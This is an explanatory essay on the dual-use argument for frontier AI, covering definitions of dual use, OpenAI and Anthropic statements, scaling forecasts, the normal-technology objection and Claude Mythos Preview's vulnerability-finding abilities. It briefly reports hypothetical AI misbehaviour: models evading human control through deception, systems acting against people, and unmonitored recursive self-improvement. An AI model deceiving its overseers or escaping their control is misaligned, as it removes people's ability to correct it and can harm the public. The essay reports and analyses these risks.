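# The dual-use argument for frontier AI: great benefit and catastrophic risk from the same capability

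## The argument in outline and the meanings of "dual use"

Leading AI developers use the dual-use argument for frontier AI to explain why they build a technology that they also call dangerous. The argument consists of three claims: AI is extremely powerful, that power can do great good, and the same power can do catastrophic harm. The companies most closely associated with it are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. They have usually concluded from it that a careful developer should keep building, a further step referred to below as the case for continuing. Lately some of their leaders have used the same claims to call for slowing down.

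A single model can illustrate all three. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text and computer code). The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model can detect highly complicated software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let outsiders do things a program's owner never intended. It can also work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time a hacker needs to mount an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. An engineer trying to repair a hospital's records system and a thief trying to break into it would use such a model in the same way until it found a vulnerability.

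President Donald Trump acted on both the benefit and the risk in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain advanced models for their own defence, and he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the first international AI Safety Summit, defined frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". The Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this standard changes over time. A frontier model from 2023 is now ordinary. The UK paper excluded AlphaFold,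 a system that predicts the shapes of proteins well, because it does only one kind of task and so isn't general-purpose.

A developer trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training on selected material then shapes how the model behaves. An ability such as finding software flaws can come from this training without anyone programming it. In this field, a capability is something a model can do when asked, whether or not its developer intended or permits it. The UK government has noted that users often discover capabilities that testing before release missed, and that inexpensive additions, such as better instructions or a web browser, can improve a model's performance long after training.

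Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical systems, or human extinction. The third claim concerns events such as an engineered pandemic or an attack that disables power grids across a country, which are far more harmful than the theft of a hospital database. Such harm could come from misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to cause it, or from loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them and people cannot stop them in time.

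### Three senses of "dual use"

The phrase "dual use" is older than modern AI and has meant different things to different professions. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traced it back to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which already treated the idea as familiar. There, the contrast is between civilian and military use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, apply the term to items with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, summarized in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, covers goods, software and technology that serve both civil and military purposes.

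Nuclear energy is the standard example, because the technology that generates electricity can also yield fissile material for a bomb. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, date serious concern with dual use to the nuclear programmes of the 1950s. Calling a use "military" in this sense does not automatically imply blame. A government may license the sale of a sensor to an ally's air force and refuse the same sale to a rival's, because it cares who ends up with the sensor.

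Biologists came to need a different contrast, between beneficial and harmful use. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* identifies a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism as marking the shift of attention from technologies to research itself. Published results can cross borders without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then defined "dual-use research of concern" as research that could reasonably be expected to provide something others could directly misapply against public health, agriculture or the environment.

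*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the board's hardest case, which arrived in late 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Their results might help with vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds, but might also help somebody make a weapon. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that the virologist Peter Palese thought the fatality figure was too high, because doctors were counting only the severe cases.

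Computer security has a third contrast, between defensive and offensive uses. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before a criminal does. The testers have the owner's permission, which separates them from criminals, but they often have to carry out an attack to learn whether it works, and their tools do much of what a criminal's tools do. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement under which states coordinate their export controls, added controls on equipment and software for building, delivering or communicating with "intrusion software", with the spyware trade in mind. Security companies protested that the loose wording could cover their own research, and the text ended up with exceptions for debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which engineers use to take finished software apart. Riebe and colleagues conclude that security tools overlap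 so much with intrusion tools that robust rules are hard to write.

These contrasts do not coincide. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a quantum brain scanner for assessing soldiers exposed to blasts, which is military and plainly beneficial. A pathogen grown by a terrorist is harmful but not military. So a company that refuses every defence contract has done nothing about misuse by private persons, and accepting one does not in itself mean the company has built something harmful. In the three-part argument, "dual use" has the biologists' meaning of both beneficial and harmful, so the other two senses need their own labels when they come up.

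### The 2023 legal definition

No settled definition existed when AI policy took up the phrase. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities to the government, notes the conflict between the export-control and beneficial-or-harmful senses and then borrows its wording from President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register. That order introduced the "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to

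- learn from broad data, generally without human labelling, and have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights);
- apply across a wide range of contexts; and
- perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks that seriously endanger the country's security, its economy or the health and safety of the public.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. It might also evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous capabilities.

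Every task on that list is harmful. The definition also required wide applicability, but a model can be widely applicable without doing much good. A model that cured diseases and had no dangerous skills would not have met the definition. Biden wrote of "promise and peril" in the order's opening lines, but of these the definition measured only the peril. That is sensible for a rule meant to decide which models the government should watch, but it means that "dual-use" had become a name for "dangerous enough to watch", and that a model's meeting the definition was no evidence for the claim of great benefit. The third example also stretches the word "use", since a system that escapes its operators' control is hardly being used by anyone.

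The NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, soon loosened the term further. In a report on models with downloadable weights, it used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it acknowledged that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's term *dual-use foundation model* was still in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, in May 2026. Trump's order of June 2026 uses a different category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on cyber capability alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service compared the category to the dual-use goods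 on the Wassenaar lists, but outsiders cannot check the comparison. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had finished the accompanying framework but not released it. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

### Why general-purpose AI strains the term

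Export controllers work from lists such as the EU's, which, in the European Parliament's summary, runs from nuclear materials through electronics, sensors and lasers to marine equipment and aerospace, and defines its entries by technical parameters. This works fairly well for a centrifuge or an infrared camera, because an official can say what the item is for and how good it has to be before it becomes worrying. Nobody can draw up the equivalent for a frontier model. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives this as its main doubt about the approach, because dual-use rules identify specific uses of a technology, and even testing for the full range of a general-purpose AI's capabilities is hard.

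The list of uses is open-ended, and one set of weights serves all of them. The model that finds a flaw in a bank's software also translates letters and explains organic chemistry, so a government cannot allow the export of its translation ability while restricting its hacking ability. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or put filters around it, but a refusal does not show that the model has lost the capability, which is presumably why the 2023 definition disregarded safeguards. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a study in international relations, argues that foundation models can also make it harder for one state to tell whether another's work is civilian or military.

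On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Law Review, explains why the law fitted so badly. Officials had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without identifying any such use. A person who types a question and receives an answer never sees the weights, so it is unclear that anything has been exported. And in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, complained more bluntly that the government was using export law for a job it was not designed to do.

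Some scholars would drop the label altogether. Riebe and colleagues attribute to Lin the view that information technology is general-purpose and not directly harmful in itself, and so does not belong with physics, biology and chemistry. That is a fair objection to calling a laptop dual-use, but it has less force against a model that can carry out steps of an attack on its own. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) instead argues for applying the life-science framework to language models, with its categories rewritten to fit them.

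The more workable fix is to apply "dual use" to capabilities instead of whole models, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* does. A tester can measure whether a model finds exploitable flaws in software, and one can ask who gains and who loses from that capability. The category "frontier model" is too broad for this kind of analysis.

### From the three claims to a decision

Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that anyone should build frontier AI, slow it, or stop. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue more generally that "dual use" describes what a technology might do without giving guidance on what to do about it.

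The flu experiments support these points. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals remove key details from the two papers because "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted for full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 to 6 for the other. The researchers had meanwhile paused their own work, and the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the government stopped funding selected experiments of this kind, and in 2017 it adopted a framework for reviewing proposals case by case, as Epstein relates. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. It replaced a 2024 policy that had "dual use" in its title, as ASPR, the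 federal health-preparedness office, notes. The research could both help and harm throughout this period, but the decisions changed with people's estimates of how large, likely and controllable those effects were, and with the rule they used to weigh benefit against harm.

A common rule, which *Dual-use decision making* quotes from the ethicists Miller and Selgelid, multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. For a company deciding whether to build, the comparison has to be with what happens if it does not. Write *B*₁ for the expected benefit to the world if the company builds and *B*₀ for the benefit if it abstains, *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the probability of catastrophe in each case, and *C* for the cost of the catastrophe in the same units. By this rule building is better only if

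*B*₁ − *B*₀ > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *C*.

The three claims imply that *B*₁ and *C* are large and that *p*₁ is greater than zero. They don't specify *B*₀ or *p*₀, and whether building is justified depends on both. If rivals would build much the same thing anyway, with much the same risk, the right-hand side is close to zero and a modest benefit is enough to justify building. If the company's entry speeds up everyone else, *p*₁ may be slightly higher than *p*₀, and when *C* is as large as human extinction, even a slight increase in risk can outweigh a large benefit.

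So the case for continuing needs a premise about rivals and a premise that a careful developer makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be. The case for slowing down assumes that extra time would reduce the danger and that enough other developers would slow down too. Someone who wants to stop can argue that no available amount of time will reduce the danger enough. Or they can reject the inequality itself, on the ground that no company may gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it, whatever the expected benefit.

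## How AI companies state the three claims

OpenAI's 2018 charter outlined all three claims. The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also worried that the final stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The charter is only about a page long and does not specify which diseases AGI might cure or what exactly might go wrong.

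### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI became more specific after ChatGPT made it famous. In January 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us", as Bove reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023). A month later the company published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which it hoped for abundance, a much faster-growing economy, new scientific knowledge and help for everyone with almost any mental task. It also warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and social disruption, and singled out two worse cases: a superintelligent system whose aims conflict with ours, and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. OpenAI said it would be delighted if the people who called these risks fictitious turned out to be right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

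OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" summed up the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside". The phrase works better as an expression of mood than as a literal claim, because an unlimited benefit minus an unlimited harm has no definite value, so the two can't be weighed against each other.

In March 2023, Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, published *Core views on AI safety*. The company expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade. It conceded that nearly everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so".

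Anthropic saw two main sources of catastrophe. The first was technical: people supervising a system much more competent than themselves would be unable to spot its bad decisions, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second was disruption to jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, which could be disastrous in itself and could also make careful engineering harder. Anthropic gave deliberate misuse much less attention. In its scenario where safety turns out to be easy, it listed misuse among the existing problems that would grow with the technology. Three years later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five dangers, two of which were forms of misuse.

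On May 30, 2023, the heads of three rival companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, also lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

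By signing, the three men publicly named extinction as a risk of their own product, which few industry leaders do. Their signatures are little evidence of how likely any of them thought extinction was. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in three could both have signed, since either figure would justify a global effort.

### The hopeful essays of 2024

Altman and Amodei each wrote at length about the good outcome the following year. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (2024). Two to three thousand days from then is 2030 to 2032. He imagined personal assistants, customised education, help with healthcare and eventually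 AI systems that make scientific discoveries on their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*.

The harms he named had become more political. He warned that if AI stayed scarce, countries might fight wars over it and the rich might keep it for themselves. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also expected the labour market to change, but more slowly than most people feared. The warning about scarcity suits OpenAI because the remedy is to build more datacentres, which the company wants to do anyway, but the danger could still be real.

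Amodei began *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he had said so little about AI's benefits before. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist. He then discussed five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

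*Dario Amodei's Vision*, by e-Discovery Team, quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would compress into 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

He starts from the observation that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines, drive most progress in biology. He estimates that roughly one such discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also notes that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

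Amodei envisions a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs laboratory robots or human assistants, as well as analysing data. His critics in biology tend to picture AI doing only the analysis, on data that somebody else has to collect. His argument is plausible, but it draws on famous successes, and a discovery usually looks easier once someone has made it. CRISPR was an overlooked oddity in bacteria that became a tool, but there may be a hundred others that no amount of intelligence would make useful.

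### Where the companies differ in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were making the same three claims but had different things in mind. The main texts for Anthropic are two essays by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios covered in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) on January 26, and the later *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The main texts for OpenAI are Altman's *Our principles* (2026), from April, and *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in June. The plan also circulated as "Built to benefit everyone", the title used in NDTV's *OpenAI outlines vision to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone equally*.

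OpenAI now leads with ordinary people's access to AI. Altman and Pachocki write about someone working through a medical bill, starting a small business or caring for an ageing parent. One of their three goals is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Amodei still leads with medicine, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from biomedical research.

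The companies differ more in the harms they name. OpenAI's leaders worry most about power concentrating in a few companies, governments or individuals. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says less about a future AGI and more about who holds power than it did in 2018. Altman also warns about models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and models that are getting better at hacking.

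In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei sorts the dangers into five groups:

- AI systems that act against people on their own account;
- individuals or small groups who use AI to cause mass destruction;
- states or companies that use it to seize power;
- economic disruption, including mass unemployment; and
- indirect effects of very fast change.

Of the ways a small group could cause destruction, biology worries him most. But he thinks the seizure of power probably deserves more worry than small groups do. He ranks those who might seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies, including his own, last.

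Both companies therefore fear concentrated power, but they disagree about the remedy. Altman and Pachocki believe that spreading AI widely makes the world safer. Amodei worries that a "genius in everyone's pocket" might also give a disturbed person with no training the skills of a virologist. Altman answers that society should prepare defences that work against any pathogen. Amodei supports such defences but expects less of them, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. The more freely OpenAI distributes its most capable models, the more it relies on Altman being right about these defences.

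Neither company's recent texts give much information about probabilities, and the two OpenAI documents give none. Amodei describes the risk that AI systems turn against people as "real", with "a measurable probability", but rejects the idea that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act carefully. On biological weapons, he reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a would-be attacker's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting probability, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance calls for a quite different policy from doubling a one-in-ten chance.

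The companies partly use comparisons in place of numbers. OpenAI's leaders prefer electricity, and in *Our principles* Altman predicts that what people do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electric power. Altman and Pachocki write that the average lifespan had grown by about 23 years by the end of the 20th century. They credit healthcare, sanitation and other technology as well as electricity, so the figure doesn't measure what any single invention contributed. For safety, they compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests.

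Amodei compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks future systems may be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. The comparison affects which rules a reader will find sensible. Most people want electricity in every home as soon as possible, but they expect an inspector to approve an aircraft before it flies, and they would not want plutonium in private homes.

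### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he defines it as a model that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing;
- can do whatever a person can do by working remotely on a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people;
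- takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them by itself, asking for clarification when necessary;
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer; and
- can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with the copies working separately or together.

He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2026 he asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who has to report on 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere around 2027. He thought a competent report would probably call them the most serious threat in a century.

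Much of the claimed power comes from running many copies of a model. A company that has trained a brilliant model can use the same machines to run a million copies of it, while a university can't duplicate a brilliant chemist. By this reasoning, a model somewhat worse than a Nobel Prize winner could still be extremely powerful, so the claim depends little on whether any machine is truly a genius.

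### The scaling argument

The reason for expecting such a system soon is a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. As developers train larger models with more data and computation, the models' average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. The error is usually proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the amount of computation and *a* is a small positive number, so every tenfold increase in *C* reduces the error by the same percentage.

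According to Anthropic, several of its future founders made this relationship precise in 2019, when the computation going into the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Someone who knew both facts could predict that models would keep improving, even without knowing how they would learn any particular skill. Altman made the same argument in "The Intelligence Age", writing that deep learning, the method behind these models, "got predictably better with scale" (quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age*).

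A claim about abilities needs more support than a curve of prediction errors. Amodei adds the observation that models have improved at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The restriction to measurable skills is important because it is easy to measure whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but much harder to measure whether someone has chosen a good research question or handled a frightened patient well.

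If each equal step takes ten times the computation of the one before, progress from scale also lasts only as long as somebody pays the rising cost. In 2023 Anthropic pointed out that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. In April 2026 Altman defended his company's practice of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

Still, predictions that AI progress would stall have a poor record. Anthropic recalled that in 2019 it seemed possible that difficulties with logical reasoning, long-term memory or processing images as well as text would stop progress. By 2023, reasoning and images no longer looked like barriers.

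Amodei adds that progress might speed up because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, so each model helps build the next. In January 2026, he thought a model might be able to build its successor by itself within one to two years. That would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems with little human help. Altman and Pachocki are a little more cautious and think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside human researchers.

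These dates deserve some suspicion. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away, so about a year had passed and his earliest date had moved back by about a year. He has always presented it as an earliest date and allowed that the wait could be considerably longer, so its passing would not refute him, but this also makes the date hard to test.

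### Evidence from 2026

Models' current abilities are better evidence than a forecast. Near the start of 2026, METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, assessed Anthropic's Opus 4.5. According to Amodei's account, excerpted by skybrian in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, METR found that the model could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. That is far more than answering a single question, but an employee who failed half of such assignments would need close supervision, and Amodei's definition requires days or weeks of work.

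In January, Amodei described models as "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems in mathematics and reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, whereas four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line.

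Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview and its ability to find software vulnerabilities. He argues that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now have strategic consequences for whole countries. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments acted as if it were true. In January Amodei had complained that some American policymakers denied that AI posed any risks. By June President Trump had signed his order on models with advanced hacking abilities.

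This is strong evidence of extreme power in one field, but weaker evidence for a country of geniuses, because software suits AI unusually well. A model can run code, detect a failure and try again within seconds, thousands of times, without anyone's permission. Testing a new drug requires giving it to patients and waiting for the results.

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

The best-known objection to the companies' picture concerns the waiting. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. It opposes treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit common to hopeful and gloomy visions alike. OpenAI's favourite comparison is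 to a normal technology by this definition, so a reader who takes it seriously has already accepted part of the paper's case.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a research organisation to study what holds AI's effects back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026), they call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", but they expect the pace at which it transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They criticise the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will sweep away human and organisational obstacles. Their example is the prediction that a century of progress will fit into a few years, for which they link to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

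That is a little unfair to Amodei. In the same essay he rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He says it would be limited by how fast cells grow, by data that may not exist, by systems too chaotic to predict, and by the laws of physics. Human laws, habits and governments would also slow it down, and he gives clinical trials as an example. But unlike Kapoor and colleagues, he expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors" over time, for instance by inventing experiments that no longer need live animals or by helping to improve the trial system.

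Both sides use medicine as an example. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, reports that Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and that they ask whether people can redesign the trials. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. At that pace, a drug that entered the process on the day powerful AI arrived would finish too late for the five-year version of his forecast, and one that entered in the fourth year would also miss the ten-year version. Discoveries could keep to Amodei's schedule, but most patients would get the resulting treatments later unless the process became much faster.

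Amodei knows this, and by 2026 he was asking for reforms. Regulators could accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, or let researchers replace part of a trial's comparison group with a statistical model. Drugs with larger effects would also need smaller trials, but the other two changes depend on officials and legislators, who Amodei says in the same essay act very slowly. His 2026 account of how quickly benefits will arrive supports his critics better than it supports his own 2024 forecast.

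*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, suggests that people like the normal-technology view mainly because they want it to be true, and warns that superintelligent AI could bring changes of a different order. A general reason to take that possibility seriously is that institutions are slow partly because people need time to read, argue and learn, which would matter less if AI systems did most of the work of a company or an agency. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility, since they want evidence on the prospects for recursive self-improvement.

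### What the objection leaves of the other two claims

Kapoor and his co-authors accept a more modest claim of great benefit. They think advanced AI could do broad good, but expect the good to arrive as institutions adapt. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki come close to agreeing. They point out that electricity did not transform every household overnight, and that "frontier capability is only part of the job". If benefits depend on institutions adapting, training a better model a year early does not bring every benefit forward by a year. A hospital that takes six years to change its procedures may gain very little from getting the model a year earlier.

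Whether slow institutions delay great harm depends on the kind of harm. They would delay mass unemployment, because employers must first buy the systems, reorganise the work and decide whom to dismiss. But an attacker can use AI to break into a hospital's records without waiting for any institution to adopt it. Attackers are limited instead by their own character and materials. Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears about biological weapons is that most people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project lasting months. Slow institutions don't strengthen these limits, and they may make the harm worse by delaying the software repairs and vaccines that would reduce it.

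Harm from AI systems that nobody can control falls somewhere in between, because it depends partly on how much authority people give them. Sceptics and those alarmed about AI have found some agreement on this risk. In November 2025 Kapoor and several colleagues wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) treats the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals as unsolved. Its recommendations include keeping AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, requiring developers to be open about their work and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption would allow time for such precautions if the institutions responsible for them act quickly enough.

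## Whether benefit and harm come from the same capability

The three-part argument assumes that benefit and harm come from the same capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that "the same capabilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands" also make them invaluable for repairing important software. This link matters because a developer that could remove the dangerous capability and keep the useful one would face no dilemma and would have no excuse for selling both.

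The claim that benefit and harm come from the same capability has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, both uses depend on one ability in the model, so any change to the weights that removes the harmful use also removes the helpful one. In the weak form, the uses overlap, but people can still get most of the good without most of the harm by controlling who uses the model, which requests it answers or what it learns from. Morphine illustrates both forms. It relieves pain and slows breathing through the same receptor, so chemists have struggled to remove the dangerous effect, yet hospitals use it safely every day because they control who receives it and how much.

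### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Computer security is a good test because it seems to involve one harmless skill and one harmful one. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovering a vulnerability from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to make a program misbehave. An attacker needs both skills but a defender apparently needs only the first, so a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be an ideal product.

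There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can build such a model. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and explaining why a line of code is unsafe takes much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Defenders, such as penetration testers, also use exploits. AI tools report many suspected flaws that don't exist, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models.

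The flaws that Mythos Preview found show what defenders stand to gain. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic reported all of these flaws to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes by the time of the announcement.

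Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Epoch AI's reviewers then asked how unusual Mythos Preview was. They combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

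They found discovery much harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small models with downloadable weights can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

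Security professionals gave similar accounts. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco of the networking company Cisco praised the model for scanning code quickly and helping to reduce false alarms. Another person said it could find more than earlier models with less detailed instructions, which makes both attack and defense easier for beginners.

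The clearest advance was therefore in the skill closer to attack, while part of the defensive gain may have come from paying to search for flaws that weaker models could also have found. Defenders could have found those flaws without the most dangerous model available, provided someone funded the work. The strong form of the argument is more convincing for subtle flaws that only the best models can find and confirm.

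### The race between repair and attack

The same capability can help both attackers and defenders, but not equally. The offence-defence balance describes which side it helps more, and in computer security that depends heavily on time. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix (a patch), release it and get people to install it. Users are in danger from when the attacker finishes until they install the patch.

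Suppose either side needs a year to find a flaw. The attacker then needs a month to write an exploit, and the defender needs three months to get a patch to users. If both sides start together, the attacker is ready after 13 months and users have the patch after 15, so users are exposed for two months. Now suppose AI cuts the search and the exploit-writing to a day each. The attacker is ready in two days, but the defender still needs three months after finding the flaw, so users are exposed for almost three months. Both sides have the same tool, but the defender is worse off because AI sped up both of the attacker's steps and only the defender's search.

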